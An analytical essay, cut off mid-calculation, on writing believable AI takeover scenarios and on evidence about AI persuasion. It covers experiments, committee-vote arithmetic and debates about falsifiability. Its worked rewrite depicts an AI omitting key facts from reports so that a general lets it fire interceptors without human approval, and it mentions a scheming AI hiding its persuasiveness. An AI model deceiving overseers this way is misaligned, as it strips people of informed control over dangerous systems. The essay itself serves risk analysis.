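A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* asked what catastrophic thing an AI would convince people of that human advisers would not. Human technical advisers are also often biased. For example, they exaggerate the threats their own field studies. Politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to them on almost everything. The commenter also suspected that developers would control what their AIs said about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

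The author had no particular belief in mind. Many individually harmless decisions, such as distrusting one adviser, might be catastrophic together, or a few very important decisions might be enough. The author thought human advisers had done limited damage because each could influence few decision-makers, and because those decision-makers still did most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI that summarises the documents and conversations a politician relies on would take over part of that thinking.

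The commenter had been thinking of weaker AIs, and accepted that leaders would be tempted to defer to ones as capable as Agent-4 or Agent-5. But the commenter found it odd to call this persuasion, since the argument depends on the AI's competence and hardly at all on its persuasive skill.

That is a fair complaint about the post's title, but good news for a scenario writer, because a human author can describe a year of good advice much more easily than a superhuman speech. The original question is harder to dismiss, because a scenario can't rely on many small decisions without saying what some of them are, just as *AI 2027* can't show a political trade by referring to "Senator X". The writer should be able to name the adviser who loses his job, the advice he would have given, and what goes wrong without it.

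### Bargains that benefit both sides

A persuader doesn't have to lie or flatter. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that is in their interests and show them true evidence that it is. He compares a good persuader to a financial market maker, who buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them later to people who want to buy, and keeps a small part of the price. Both customers are better off. Similarly, if someone has nothing the persuader wants, the persuader may still be able to arrange an exchange of favours between that person and someone else, and earn some gratitude from each.

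His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate in the 1950s. The job had little formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Committee seats were assigned largely by seniority, so many senators had ones they didn't particularly want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap. They got better seats, were grateful to Johnson, and knew not to displease him. He also found out who needed campaign money and who needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they still made deals with him.

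An AI could do this with far more people and would learn more about what they want each time it helped one of them. Binder calls this kind of persuasion a lower bound, since an AI that could also deceive would be at least as persuasive. He expects even the lower bound to be well above human ability if the AI is intelligent enough.

The account also explains why people might keep making deals that leave them all worse off. Suppose 100 officials are each offered a favour worth 10 points, and every accepted favour makes the AI more powerful, which takes 1 point from each of the 100 officials. An official who accepts gains 10 and loses 1, so accepting is worth 9 points more than refusing, whatever the others do. If all of them accept, each gains 10 and loses 100. The numbers are invented, but officials in this position could see the danger clearly and still take the deal, which makes a better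 story than one that needs them all to be foolish.

This method would turn the vague favour in *AI 2027* into a scene in which both sides get what they want and start telling the AI what they need next. The writer then has to show the AI collecting what it is owed. A senator who would trade a vote on farm subsidies for a committee seat would not necessarily trade away control of nuclear weapons. If she does so in the story, the writer has to show a series of smaller deals that leads there, or admit that something else persuaded her.

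Johnson also cajoled and harassed people with great persistence, so his career is not a clean test of the idea either. His colleagues could have chosen another leader. Competition might similarly restrain an AI, since rival AIs could offer people better terms, and an AI on the official's side could compare the offers. Binder doubts that competition would stay even, because an AI that finds slightly better deals could use the proceeds to pull further ahead.

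### Let small nudges add up

In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, one copy of the AI can write a reply every second, so it can correspond with more than 3,600 people if each waits about an hour for an answer. The AI's copies have little control over any one person and only "nudge" society. Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project also uses nudges, in the form of speeches, posts and slightly biased news feeds.

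It is harder to show that a million nudges would change who governs a country than to write a single nudge. A reader of Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project compared Agent-5's subtle influence with what TikTok could have done a few years ago. The reader doubted that TikTok could have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power, because the losing side would notice such a large shift. Kastner replied that the chief executive in his story already has power and prestige. He tentatively thought that these, together with knowing what everyone wants, could be enough even for an AI no better at politics than the best humans.

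Another commenter thought a mechanism was missing. Research shows that large groups can be nudged, but the commenter knew of no evidence that AIs could get particular people to do particular things. A writer can supply part of the mechanism by saying where the effects of the nudges combine.

Suppose the plan needs approval from three nine-member committees, each deciding by majority vote. If every member has a 40 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of the others, each committee has about a 27 per cent chance of approving, and the chance that all three approve is about 2 per cent. If the AI raises every member's chance to 60 per cent, each committee's chance rises to about 73 per cent, and the chance that all three approve rises to about 39 per cent. The AI has multiplied the plan's odds of success by about 34 by multiplying each member's odds of voting yes by 2.25.

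The result depends heavily on the members making up their own minds. If they all follow their chair, and the AI raises each chair's chance of approving from 40 to 60 per cent, the chance that all three committees approve rises from about 6 to 22 per cent, and the odds rise only about fourfold. Nudges therefore add up best in a plot with many separate decisions. A writer should say what those decisions are and show at least one nudge in full, because otherwise the story only asserts that many small influences added up.

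### Put a sample argument in a note

A two-page argument slows a story down. *AI 2027* often avoids this by moving the detail to a footnote, as it does with the fake tool and the weapons that Agent-5 offers the generals. Doubtful readers can check the note, and others can skip it. In a note, the writer can also present the argument as roughly the kind of thing the AI might say, which is harder in the main text because the argument has to persuade there.

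A note might give two or three arguments, each for a different listener, and indicate which listeners each argument would fail to persuade. It is also a natural place to include a model-generated conversation.

A note can easily answer a different question from the reader's. The list of weapons, for example, doesn't explain why the generals believed in the Chinese threat. Calling an argument a mere sample can also become an excuse for a weak one, because readers must then trust that the real argument, which nobody has seen, would be better.

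### Limit the AI to plans that a human could follow

A writer can limit the AI to actions that a clever human could have thought of and explained. *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* applies a similar limit to its technical details, using only neural network effects that researchers already knew about in 2022.

In 2023 a blogger tried the idea in a series of Twitter polls. The polls described a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet, much faster than people and able to copy itself. It could not improve its own design, invent new technology or control minds. Its deliberately plain ten-step plan included making money, paying or otherwise getting people to do things, preventing other superintelligences from existing, gaining power, and putting its own people in charge. For each step, respondents judged how likely it was to work if the earlier steps had worked. At the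 end, 34.1 per cent thought the AI would probably win and 49.1 per cent thought it wouldn't.

Few respondents doubted that the AI could make money or hire people. They objected most often to the step in which it prevents rivals from existing. 43.7 per cent thought this step would probably work and 48.6 per cent thought it wouldn't. This suggests that a scenario writer could spend less space on how the AI recruits its helpers and more on why no other AI stops it. The percentages mean little, because the answers were inconsistent with one another. Many people seem to have applied a general view of AI to every step.

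Limiting the AI's plans also makes its persuasive speech easier to write. Some people who believe in superpersuasion point out that great salesmen, politicians and cult leaders each succeed with some listeners and fail with others. An AI that could imitate all of them, and knew which one to imitate, might succeed with most people. A human author could write every one of those conversations, because the superhuman part would be choosing correctly each time. The author would still have to explain how the AI knows which approach to choose, and what happens when it chooses wrong.

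The blogger worried that this sort of generosity misleads readers. If the AI in a story can use only human plans, they may imagine that a real one would have nothing better, and start to think of humanity as the plucky underdog in a film. A writer can reduce the risk by saying that the limit is meant to make the argument easier to check and isn't a prediction about what an AI could do.

### A worked rewrite

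Here is a bare sentence of the kind that appears in many takeover stories:

> In March the AI convinces the generals to let it fire the interceptors without asking.

A fuller version might read:

> General Hobart commands nine missile-defence sites. She has always insisted that an officer approve every launch, because a computer once mistook an airliner for a missile in an exercise. In March the AI that summarises her exercise reports sends her a page on the latest forty. It correctly lists eleven in which the officer approved the launch too late, but leaves out that in four of those the officer was making sure the target was not a civilian aircraft. Her staff could read the full reports in two days, but the AI has worked for her for a year without a mistake that anyone noticed, she testifies to Congress in the morning, and a rival country tested a faster missile last week. Colonel Dunn,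 who ran one of the four exercises, objects because he thinks the officer was right to wait. Hobart asks the AI, which confirms his account and suggests that officers keep control whenever a civilian aircraft is within fifty miles. Dunn suspects there were other cases, but he can't name one. Hobart lets the AI fire without approval at two of the nine sites for ninety days.

The new version combines several methods without having anyone say anything brilliant. Hobart trusts the AI because of its record, and the AI shows her true but incomplete evidence and offers her a safeguard she wants.

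It also shows that the original sentence left out most of what the AI has to do. A plausible general would give the AI control of two sites for three months, but the plot probably needs it to control all nine permanently. The writer has to either add a second step, in which the trial goes well and someone extends it, or accept an AI with less control.

The bare sentence mentioned only "the generals", which also concealed who could make this decision and gave readers nothing specific to correct. A reader who knows the armed forces might now object that Hobart couldn't change the rules for launching missiles without lawyers and the defence secretary. If so, the AI has more people to persuade, and some of them may not use it to summarise their reports.

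The rewrite lets readers ask how much the deception mattered. If the AI had been honest, Hobart would have learned that officers were simply too slow in seven of the forty exercises, not eleven. She might have approved the trial anyway, in which case the AI took a risk for nothing. If she would have refused, the plan's success depends on whether someone reads the reports. The plan might have failed if Dunn had known about one more exercise or if Congress had met two days later.

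Finally, a dishonest human aide could have done everything the AI does here. The step passes the substitution test, so it is easier to believe, but it doesn't support the claim that the AI is superhumanly persuasive. A writer making that claim has to include something the aide couldn't do, such as preparing a different but equally suitable page for every commander in the country on the same afternoon.

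### When to leave the assertion bare

If the plot would continue the same way after a refusal, one sentence is enough for the persuasion step, and a page of detail would make it look more important than it is. A writer may also leave out details that would help a real manipulator. Readers need to know that Hobart's page omitted four cases and why she didn't check, but the story can tell them this without giving instructions for doing the same to a real general.

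Every added detail also makes a forecast less likely to come true, and the resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warn readers not to become too attached to one version of events. Explaining the book's setup, Yudkowsky and Soares add that critics could easily find implausible details in any story they told. Hobart, Dunn and the fifty-mile rule will almost certainly never exist, but showing that the rule is unrealistic doesn't show that no AI could ever win control of missile defences.

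A bare assertion is therefore the better choice when the writer believes that many routes lead to a result and has no reason to prefer one. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, for example, describes in one sentence an AI that manipulates its way to power, says that nobody can predict exactly how this would happen, and claims only that such takeovers become possible once AIs have certain dangerous capabilities. Readers can assess that claim without a plot by asking whether those capabilities would be enough.

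A scenario whose events depend on the persuasion can't rely on this defence as easily, because the reader also has to take the claim that there are many routes on trust. But the writer can put the general claim in the story and one worked route in a note, labelled as an example. If a critic shows that the route would fail, the writer can offer another. If the writer can't think of another, they have less reason to believe that there are many.

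## Checking the persuasion step against experiments and real-world use

A writer who can't think of a second route can still point to evidence that AI systems change people's minds. Most of it comes from experiments in which someone chats with an AI for a few minutes and then reports whether their opinion has changed. AI systems now persuade people better than expert humans do in such experiments. It is much less certain that an AI could persuade a general or a committee, partly because AI persuasion has had so little visible effect outside experiments.

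### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues made the most demanding comparison so far. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI side used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

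The researchers sought out humans who might win. The debaters, who chose the policy questions themselves, had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how many points each group shifted agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

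| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
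| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As before, plus eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, which did slightly better than the AI's overall average.

With the coaching tool, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, was still four points behind the AI.

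The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' company had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, and many others reported from the paper's first version that the AI was "nearly 3x" as effective as the canvassers. In the revised version, it was slightly more than three times as effective. Neither multiple is precise, because the canvassers' true effect could be anything from under 2 pence to almost 12.

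In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks the paper overstates this result, since giving away part of a pound may have little to do with larger donations. It has even less to do with handing over control of missiles. Opinions are also an unreliable guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues say it also showed that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. A scenario in which an official comes to agree with the AI therefore still needs a reason for him to sign the order.

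Most of the change in opinion also wears off. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

### An advantage in quantity

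The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 when the researchers held it to human message lengths and writing speeds. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, and how much of what they heard was false had almost no bearing on whether they felt lied to.

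The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and did no better. But nothing in the results suggests that the AI had found a phrase people couldn't resist.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study with similar findings, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The most persuasive models packed the most information into their messages, while tailoring messages to the individual added little. This is some evidence against a plot like Alex Kastner's, in which the AI learns what persuades each person. However, the models in the study knew only a few facts about their listeners,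 such as their attitudes and demographics, whereas Agent-5 would have years of a person's private messages.

A writer who wants to show the advantage that researchers have measured should therefore show the AI producing many claims quickly. For example, a general might raise three objections to an AI's plan and within minutes receive a page on each. The pages contain 37 claims in all, four of them wrong. She checks two, and both are correct. Readers can believe this even if no sentence on the pages is brilliant, but they may also ask why she didn't give the pages to her staff to check.

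The same scene would be harder to justify as a spoken conversation. A human adviser can talk about as fast as an AI's video avatar, so the AI would probably lose much of its advantage in how much it can say. Its voice or manner might give it a different advantage, but these experiments didn't test that. They do offer a little evidence against relying on charm, since human persuaders who depended mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions were no more persuasive than those who depended on facts.

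### Voters, and the studies that found a tie

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans chat with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advert. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

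The same project included a smaller experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, which was the subject of a ballot measure in Massachusetts. Opinions moved by 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, compared with about 4.5 points for professionally made video adverts on policy issues. Americans had probably heard much less about psychedelics than about Trump before talking to the chatbots. According to Scientific American, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, and the chatbots were less persuasive when they couldn't use evidence.

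In a meta-analysis of seven older studies, from 2023 to 2025, Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and language models. The results varied widely, and Tadepalli attributes most of that variation to the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. So AI's recent lead comes partly from better models and partly from experiments that allow conversation.

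### Little sign of it outside experiments

If AI could move voters by several points in a few minutes, we might expect to see the effect in election results. Tadepalli looked for it in the November 2026 US midterms. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. Yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by around four points in key races, the opposite of what effective Republican adverts would produce.

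This is weak evidence on its own. Many things can skew a poll, and an advert made with AI doesn't answer anyone's objections. Text messages are closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns whose chatbots can hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day, sometimes aiming to change their minds. One campaign found that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied. Tadepalli adds that 10 to 20 per cent of those kept going for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

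Tadepalli's other main example is foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on it described five covert operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report, from 2024, predates the models that beat the debaters, and it covers only the operations OpenAI caught.

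Linch reached a similar conclusion from AI adoption rates. Businesses that depend on persuasion have adopted AI about as fast as other office employers, and much more slowly than software companies. If AI could do much of a good salesperson's job, these businesses should be adopting it faster. By December 2026 Linch placed the AI systems of mid-2026 between experts and the very best humans in laboratory settings, but only between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. The real-world estimate uses a broad definition of persuasion that includes long relationships and building movements, so part of the gap comes from measuring different things.

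Linch also describes a case in which AI looked more persuasive in a real setting than in a test. OpenAI had asked contractors to rate GPT-4o's arguments against ones from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself without telling its members. These accounts reached the 98th percentile for how often they changed someone's mind. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. The two figures measure different things, and the forum's members had asked to hear counterarguments. Still, a hostile AI would lie too, and most laboratories can't let their models lie that much.

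Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli agrees that the experiments are persuasion in "easy mode", because the participants have signed up to listen.

### Where "73 of 8,000" comes from

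People who make this argument often say that only 73 of about 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The figure appeared in an August 2026 feature in *Science*. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of that feature, presents it as the number of people willing to have the conversation.

The figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which used adverts on Meta's platforms to offer people $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. The adverts reached 8,253 users, of whom 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 sent at least two. The other 8,000 or so did not respond to an advert, as most people don't to most adverts, rather than refusing to talk about politics, and some probably never noticed it.

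The figure shows that recruiting strangers through advertising is hard. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. So few votes would be a poor return for a campaign, but they would be enough to decide a close election if they were in the right places.

The same paper is the source of a more alarming-sounding claim, that AI can win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect in real life but that video adverts would keep only 1 per cent of the effect they had in a survey experiment. That was the lowest estimate from twelve experts, whose median was 14 per cent. With the median figure, a vote won by adverts would cost about $7, far less than one won by the chatbot.

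The difficulty of getting attention is a real obstacle for a confined AI looking for helpers, or for one that has to win over the public through conversation. It matters little for Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, because officials already consult it for hours every day. A critic of that scenario therefore needs evidence about how well AI can persuade people who are already listening.

### Months of advice

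*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) comes closest to providing it. In the experiment, 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

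Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The result suggests that months of contact will have little effect if the AI only drops hints.

This is a problem for any plot that relies on steady, unnoticed influence. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, for example, the AI called Oracle keeps reminding a technology officer of the delays that safety testing has caused. A writer can no longer assume that many such reminders will add up to a change of mind. The problem is smaller when officials ask the AI directly what they should do. Ordinary users may hardly ever mention a particular economic policy, but a committee that oversees an AI has to discuss how much freedom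 to give it. The open conversation may therefore be a better guide to how that meeting would go than the eight weeks of hints.

Even so, both differ from the scenario in ways that matter. Some of the differences mean that the experiments understate what an AI like Agent-5 could do:

- **Trust.** In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuader was a stranger with 14 minutes. Agent-5 has a long record of good advice.
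- **Control of the evidence.** The models could only write messages. Agent-5 can supply a rigged test, design the software an official uses and arrange for the promised benefit to arrive.
- **Ability.** Agent-5 is far more capable than any model in these studies.

The effect of the extra ability is hard to estimate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a model with a thousand times the computing power would be about 5 points more persuasive, a useful gain that would still leave it far from irresistible. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it larger. According to Huxiu, Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who was among the first to study AI persuasion, suspects that humans are already closer to the upper limit of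 persuasiveness than to the lower. But neither the trend nor Willer's guess accounts for an AI that can also forge evidence.

The listeners may also resist the adviser less because they know it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less, since they saw little chance of changing its mind, and it persuaded them more. Chen and colleagues found no such difference when their chatbot discussed immigration, so the effect may be limited to questions that people don't care much about.

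Other differences mean that the experiments overstate the AI's chances. Participants had agreed to take part and lost nothing by changing their answer, whereas an official who gives an AI more power may lose her job over it. She also often knows the subject. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points) than among less informed ones (7.0 points). Members of a committee may know little about how an AI works inside, but they can ask someone who does.

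Nobody argued against the AI, either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who weren't sure what to believe. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after it had promoted a conspiracy than after it had debunked one. When the researchers corrected the false claims, the added belief went away. Counter-persuasion can therefore work even after an AI has persuaded someone, if somebody knows which claims were false and the listener hears the correction. The dissenters in *AI 2027* can't meet the first condition, because their evidence against Agent-5 is circumstantial.

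How much the fading of the effect matters depends on how long the AI needs support. If the committee votes the same afternoon and can't reverse its decision, it doesn't matter that its members would later have changed their minds. An AI that needs their support for a year has to keep renewing it, and researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated open conversations accumulate or only replace what has faded.

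Averages also hide the individuals a plot might depend on. Huxiu describes a 45-year-old British woman in one of the experiments who completely opposed harsher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads. After talking to Claude, which made many inaccurate claims, she rated her agreement at 84.7 out of 100. A writer can cite her as proof that such reversals happen, but hers was one of thousands of conversations, and the AI in a scenario may have to persuade one particular person, such as a general.

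### What a small gain does to a committee

An average shift of a few points sounds too small to matter in a takeover. Whether it does depends largely on how close the decision already was. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Ten committee members vote independently, and the AI's proposal needs six votes. If each member votes yes with probability *p*, the proposal passes with probability

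P = Σ C(10, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), summed over *k* = 6 to 10,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten.

| Each member's chance of voting yes | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 38% |
| 55% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 0.01% |

If the AI raises each member's chance of agreeing by five percentage points, its chance of success rises by twelve points when the members are evenly torn, but by almost nothing when they are hostile. Each hostile member's chance of agreeing doubles from 5% to 10%, which makes success about fifty times as likely, but the AI would still succeed only about once in 7,000 attempts.

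Kalla's results may not apply to officials, but they illustrate how smaller and larger effects would change a committee's vote. Support rose by 1 point after the eight weeks of hints and by 21 points after the open conversation. If each committee member starts with a 50 per cent chance of voting for the proposal, a 1-point gain per member raises its chance of passing from 38 to 40 per cent, and a 21-point gain raises it to 87 per cent. But if each member starts at 5 per cent, even a 21-point gain leaves the proposal with about a 2 per cent chance.

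Persuading hostile members can also be worthwhile when the committee is divided. Suppose five of the ten members will certainly vote for the proposal, and each of the other five has a 5 per cent chance of joining them, the same as each member of the hostile committee. The AI needs only one more vote, and its chance of getting it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Raising each opponent's chance to 10 per cent, the same increase as in the hostile committee, lifts that to 41 per cent.

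*AI 2027* benefits from this, because its Oversight Committee had split 6–4 over the previous system before Agent-5 said anything to it. A scenario that mentions only "the committee" omits the most important number, which is how many members were already on each side. If nine of the ten members were firmly against the AI, a persuader slightly better than a world-champion debater would almost certainly lose the vote.

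## Stating the persuasion claim so that it could be proved wrong

A scenario that gives the committee's split lets readers estimate the AI's chances and later compare that estimate with real votes. If it only describes the AI as irresistible, readers have nothing to compare, and critics seem more justified in saying that nobody could prove the persuasion step wrong. Whether they are right depends on which claim they mean, because a story about a persuasive AI makes several claims, and some are easy to refute.

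### The charge and the replies

Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they wrote "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" to answer people who say that this will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. But they want a theory that also has implications for present systems, and they object to how Yudkowsky and Soares interpret those systems' behaviour. When an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. When an AI cheats on coding tasks or flatters its users, they count that in favour of their theory. Barnett and colleagues compare discounting the good behaviour to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. A generous coworker and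 a poisoner would both bring cookies, but without some specific sign of malice the poisoning theory is implausible.

The essay argues that the theory predicts nothing about present AIs, but also that AIs would plot to kill everyone more often if the theory were right. If the second claim is right, the theory made a prediction that failed, which would make it false rather than unfalsifiable. A more charitable reading of the essay is that the theory could be tested but its defenders explain away every result that counts against it. A writer can avoid that complaint by saying in advance which results would change their mind.

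S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay by Barnett and colleagues almost line by line, thinks we should expect the absence of plots. No present AI could take over or survive without humans, so an AI that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay adds that logical arguments are evidence too. If there are good reasons to think a dangerous behaviour will appear only in very capable systems, its absence from weaker ones doesn't refute the argument. Another commenter wished the essay had addressed a stronger version of the case, in which an AI's goals need only differ from ours, not be alien. Much of the remaining discussion was about which side had the larger financial stake in its opinions, which doesn't help to decide whether either is right.

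Others reply that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. Suppose one person expects rapid AI progress to end in catastrophe, and another expects the same progress to end well. They predict the same observations until the end, so the optimist can't object that the pessimist's view is untestable when the optimist's own view is equally untestable. Someone who expected AI to remain weak made a different prediction from both, and that prediction has already failed.

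These replies protect claims about an AI's goals better than claims about its persuasiveness. A deceptive AI has a reason to hide its goals, but its persuasive ability shows whenever it uses it, and many businesses would pay for that ability. Some people predicted that AI would level off below the best human persuaders, while others predicted that it would overtake them, and in text conversations it has. So present-day evidence bears on the persuasion step of a takeover scenario, even if it doesn't settle whether an AI could persuade a general.

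If a success in an experiment would make a writer more confident in the persuasion claim, a failure has to make them less confident, at least slightly. A scheming AI might hide how persuasive it is until it needs to persuade someone, but a writer who counts successes as support can't consistently dismiss every failure as concealment.

### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "In March 2028 the AI talks the board into switching off the monitors" will be proved false by April 2028 if no board has done anything of the kind. Almost every event in a detailed scenario will fail this test, so neither the writer nor the critic learns much from it. Whether the event can be refuted depends on the date and the people involved, and hardly at all on whether the scenario asserts the persuasion or depicts it. But asserting it makes a near miss harder to recognise. Suppose a real board switches off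 half its monitors in 2028 because an AI exaggerated what they cost. If the scenario had shown the AI exaggerating the cost, readers could see how much the writer got right.

The sentence also implies that some AI could have this ability. A single success would prove that, but no failure can refute it, because a better AI may always come along. A success would also refute the claim that no AI will ever do this, which no number of failures could prove. A 2007 blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made several claims of the first kind: an AI can be charismatic, can get money, can prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Someone who revisited the post pointed out that a charmless chatbot in 2025 would not have refuted the claim about charisma, but still thought the claims had aged very well. A claim can therefore be impossible to refute and still be correct.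 Such a claim is more suspicious when someone holds it with great confidence and can't point to any test that it has passed.

When a writer only asserts that an AI persuades someone, readers can't tell which ability the writer means. "Talks the board into it" could describe what lobbyists do every week or something close to hypnosis, and a writer who has implied the second can claim to have meant the first when challenged. Writing out the AI's words would make the ability clearer, but it wouldn't make the claim that such persuasion is possible refutable either.

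Finally, the sentence contains a forecast that an AI will have the ability by March 2028. Governments deciding what to do next year need this claim more than the other two, and assertion weakens it most. *AI 2027*, for instance, rates Agent-5 as wildly superhuman at politics by December 2027, but gives no way to measure that ability. If such an AI had arrived on time, one reader could have cited the debaters it had beaten as evidence for the forecast, and another could have cited a senator who ignored its advice as evidence against it. The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore right about the possibility claim, where it can't be fixed, and about vague forecasts, which the writer can fix by being more specific.

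### Many routes to one end

Yudkowsky and Soares don't defend the specific events in the Sable story, so a refutation of one of them would not trouble them. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare predicting the order of technical breakthroughs to predicting the exact weather a month ahead. They write that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing than one, but they had no room for them. They argue that people can predict the endpoint without knowing the path when "almost all pathways have the same endpoint". They expect a realistic story to seem less plausible than theirs because real events are full of odd details, and they ask readers to imagine explaining social media to someone in 1925. The story illustrates the arguments in the first part of the book, and their case rests on those arguments.

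It can be reasonable to predict an outcome without knowing what will cause it. A doctor can predict that a 90-year-old man will die within forty years without knowing what will kill him. But the doctor has records of people dying from each of the likely causes, and those causes don't all depend on one disputed assumption.

The website offers three other ways for a story like Sable's to begin. Researchers might find a better method for long-term memory or learning, or progress might stall for a decade until someone discovers a new algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with humans patching each problem, until one day the AIs could cut humanity out if they tried. These openings differ in how AI becomes capable but leave open how it then gets people to cooperate, so all three could involve the same doubtful persuasion step. More generally, Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism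 braindump on existential risk*, is unsure whether there are many separate ways for things to go wrong, as proponents claim.

Some invented numbers show why it matters what the routes have in common. Suppose a route to takeover has four ordinary steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked, and a persuasion step with a 30 per cent chance. The whole route then has a chance of

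0.8⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.12,

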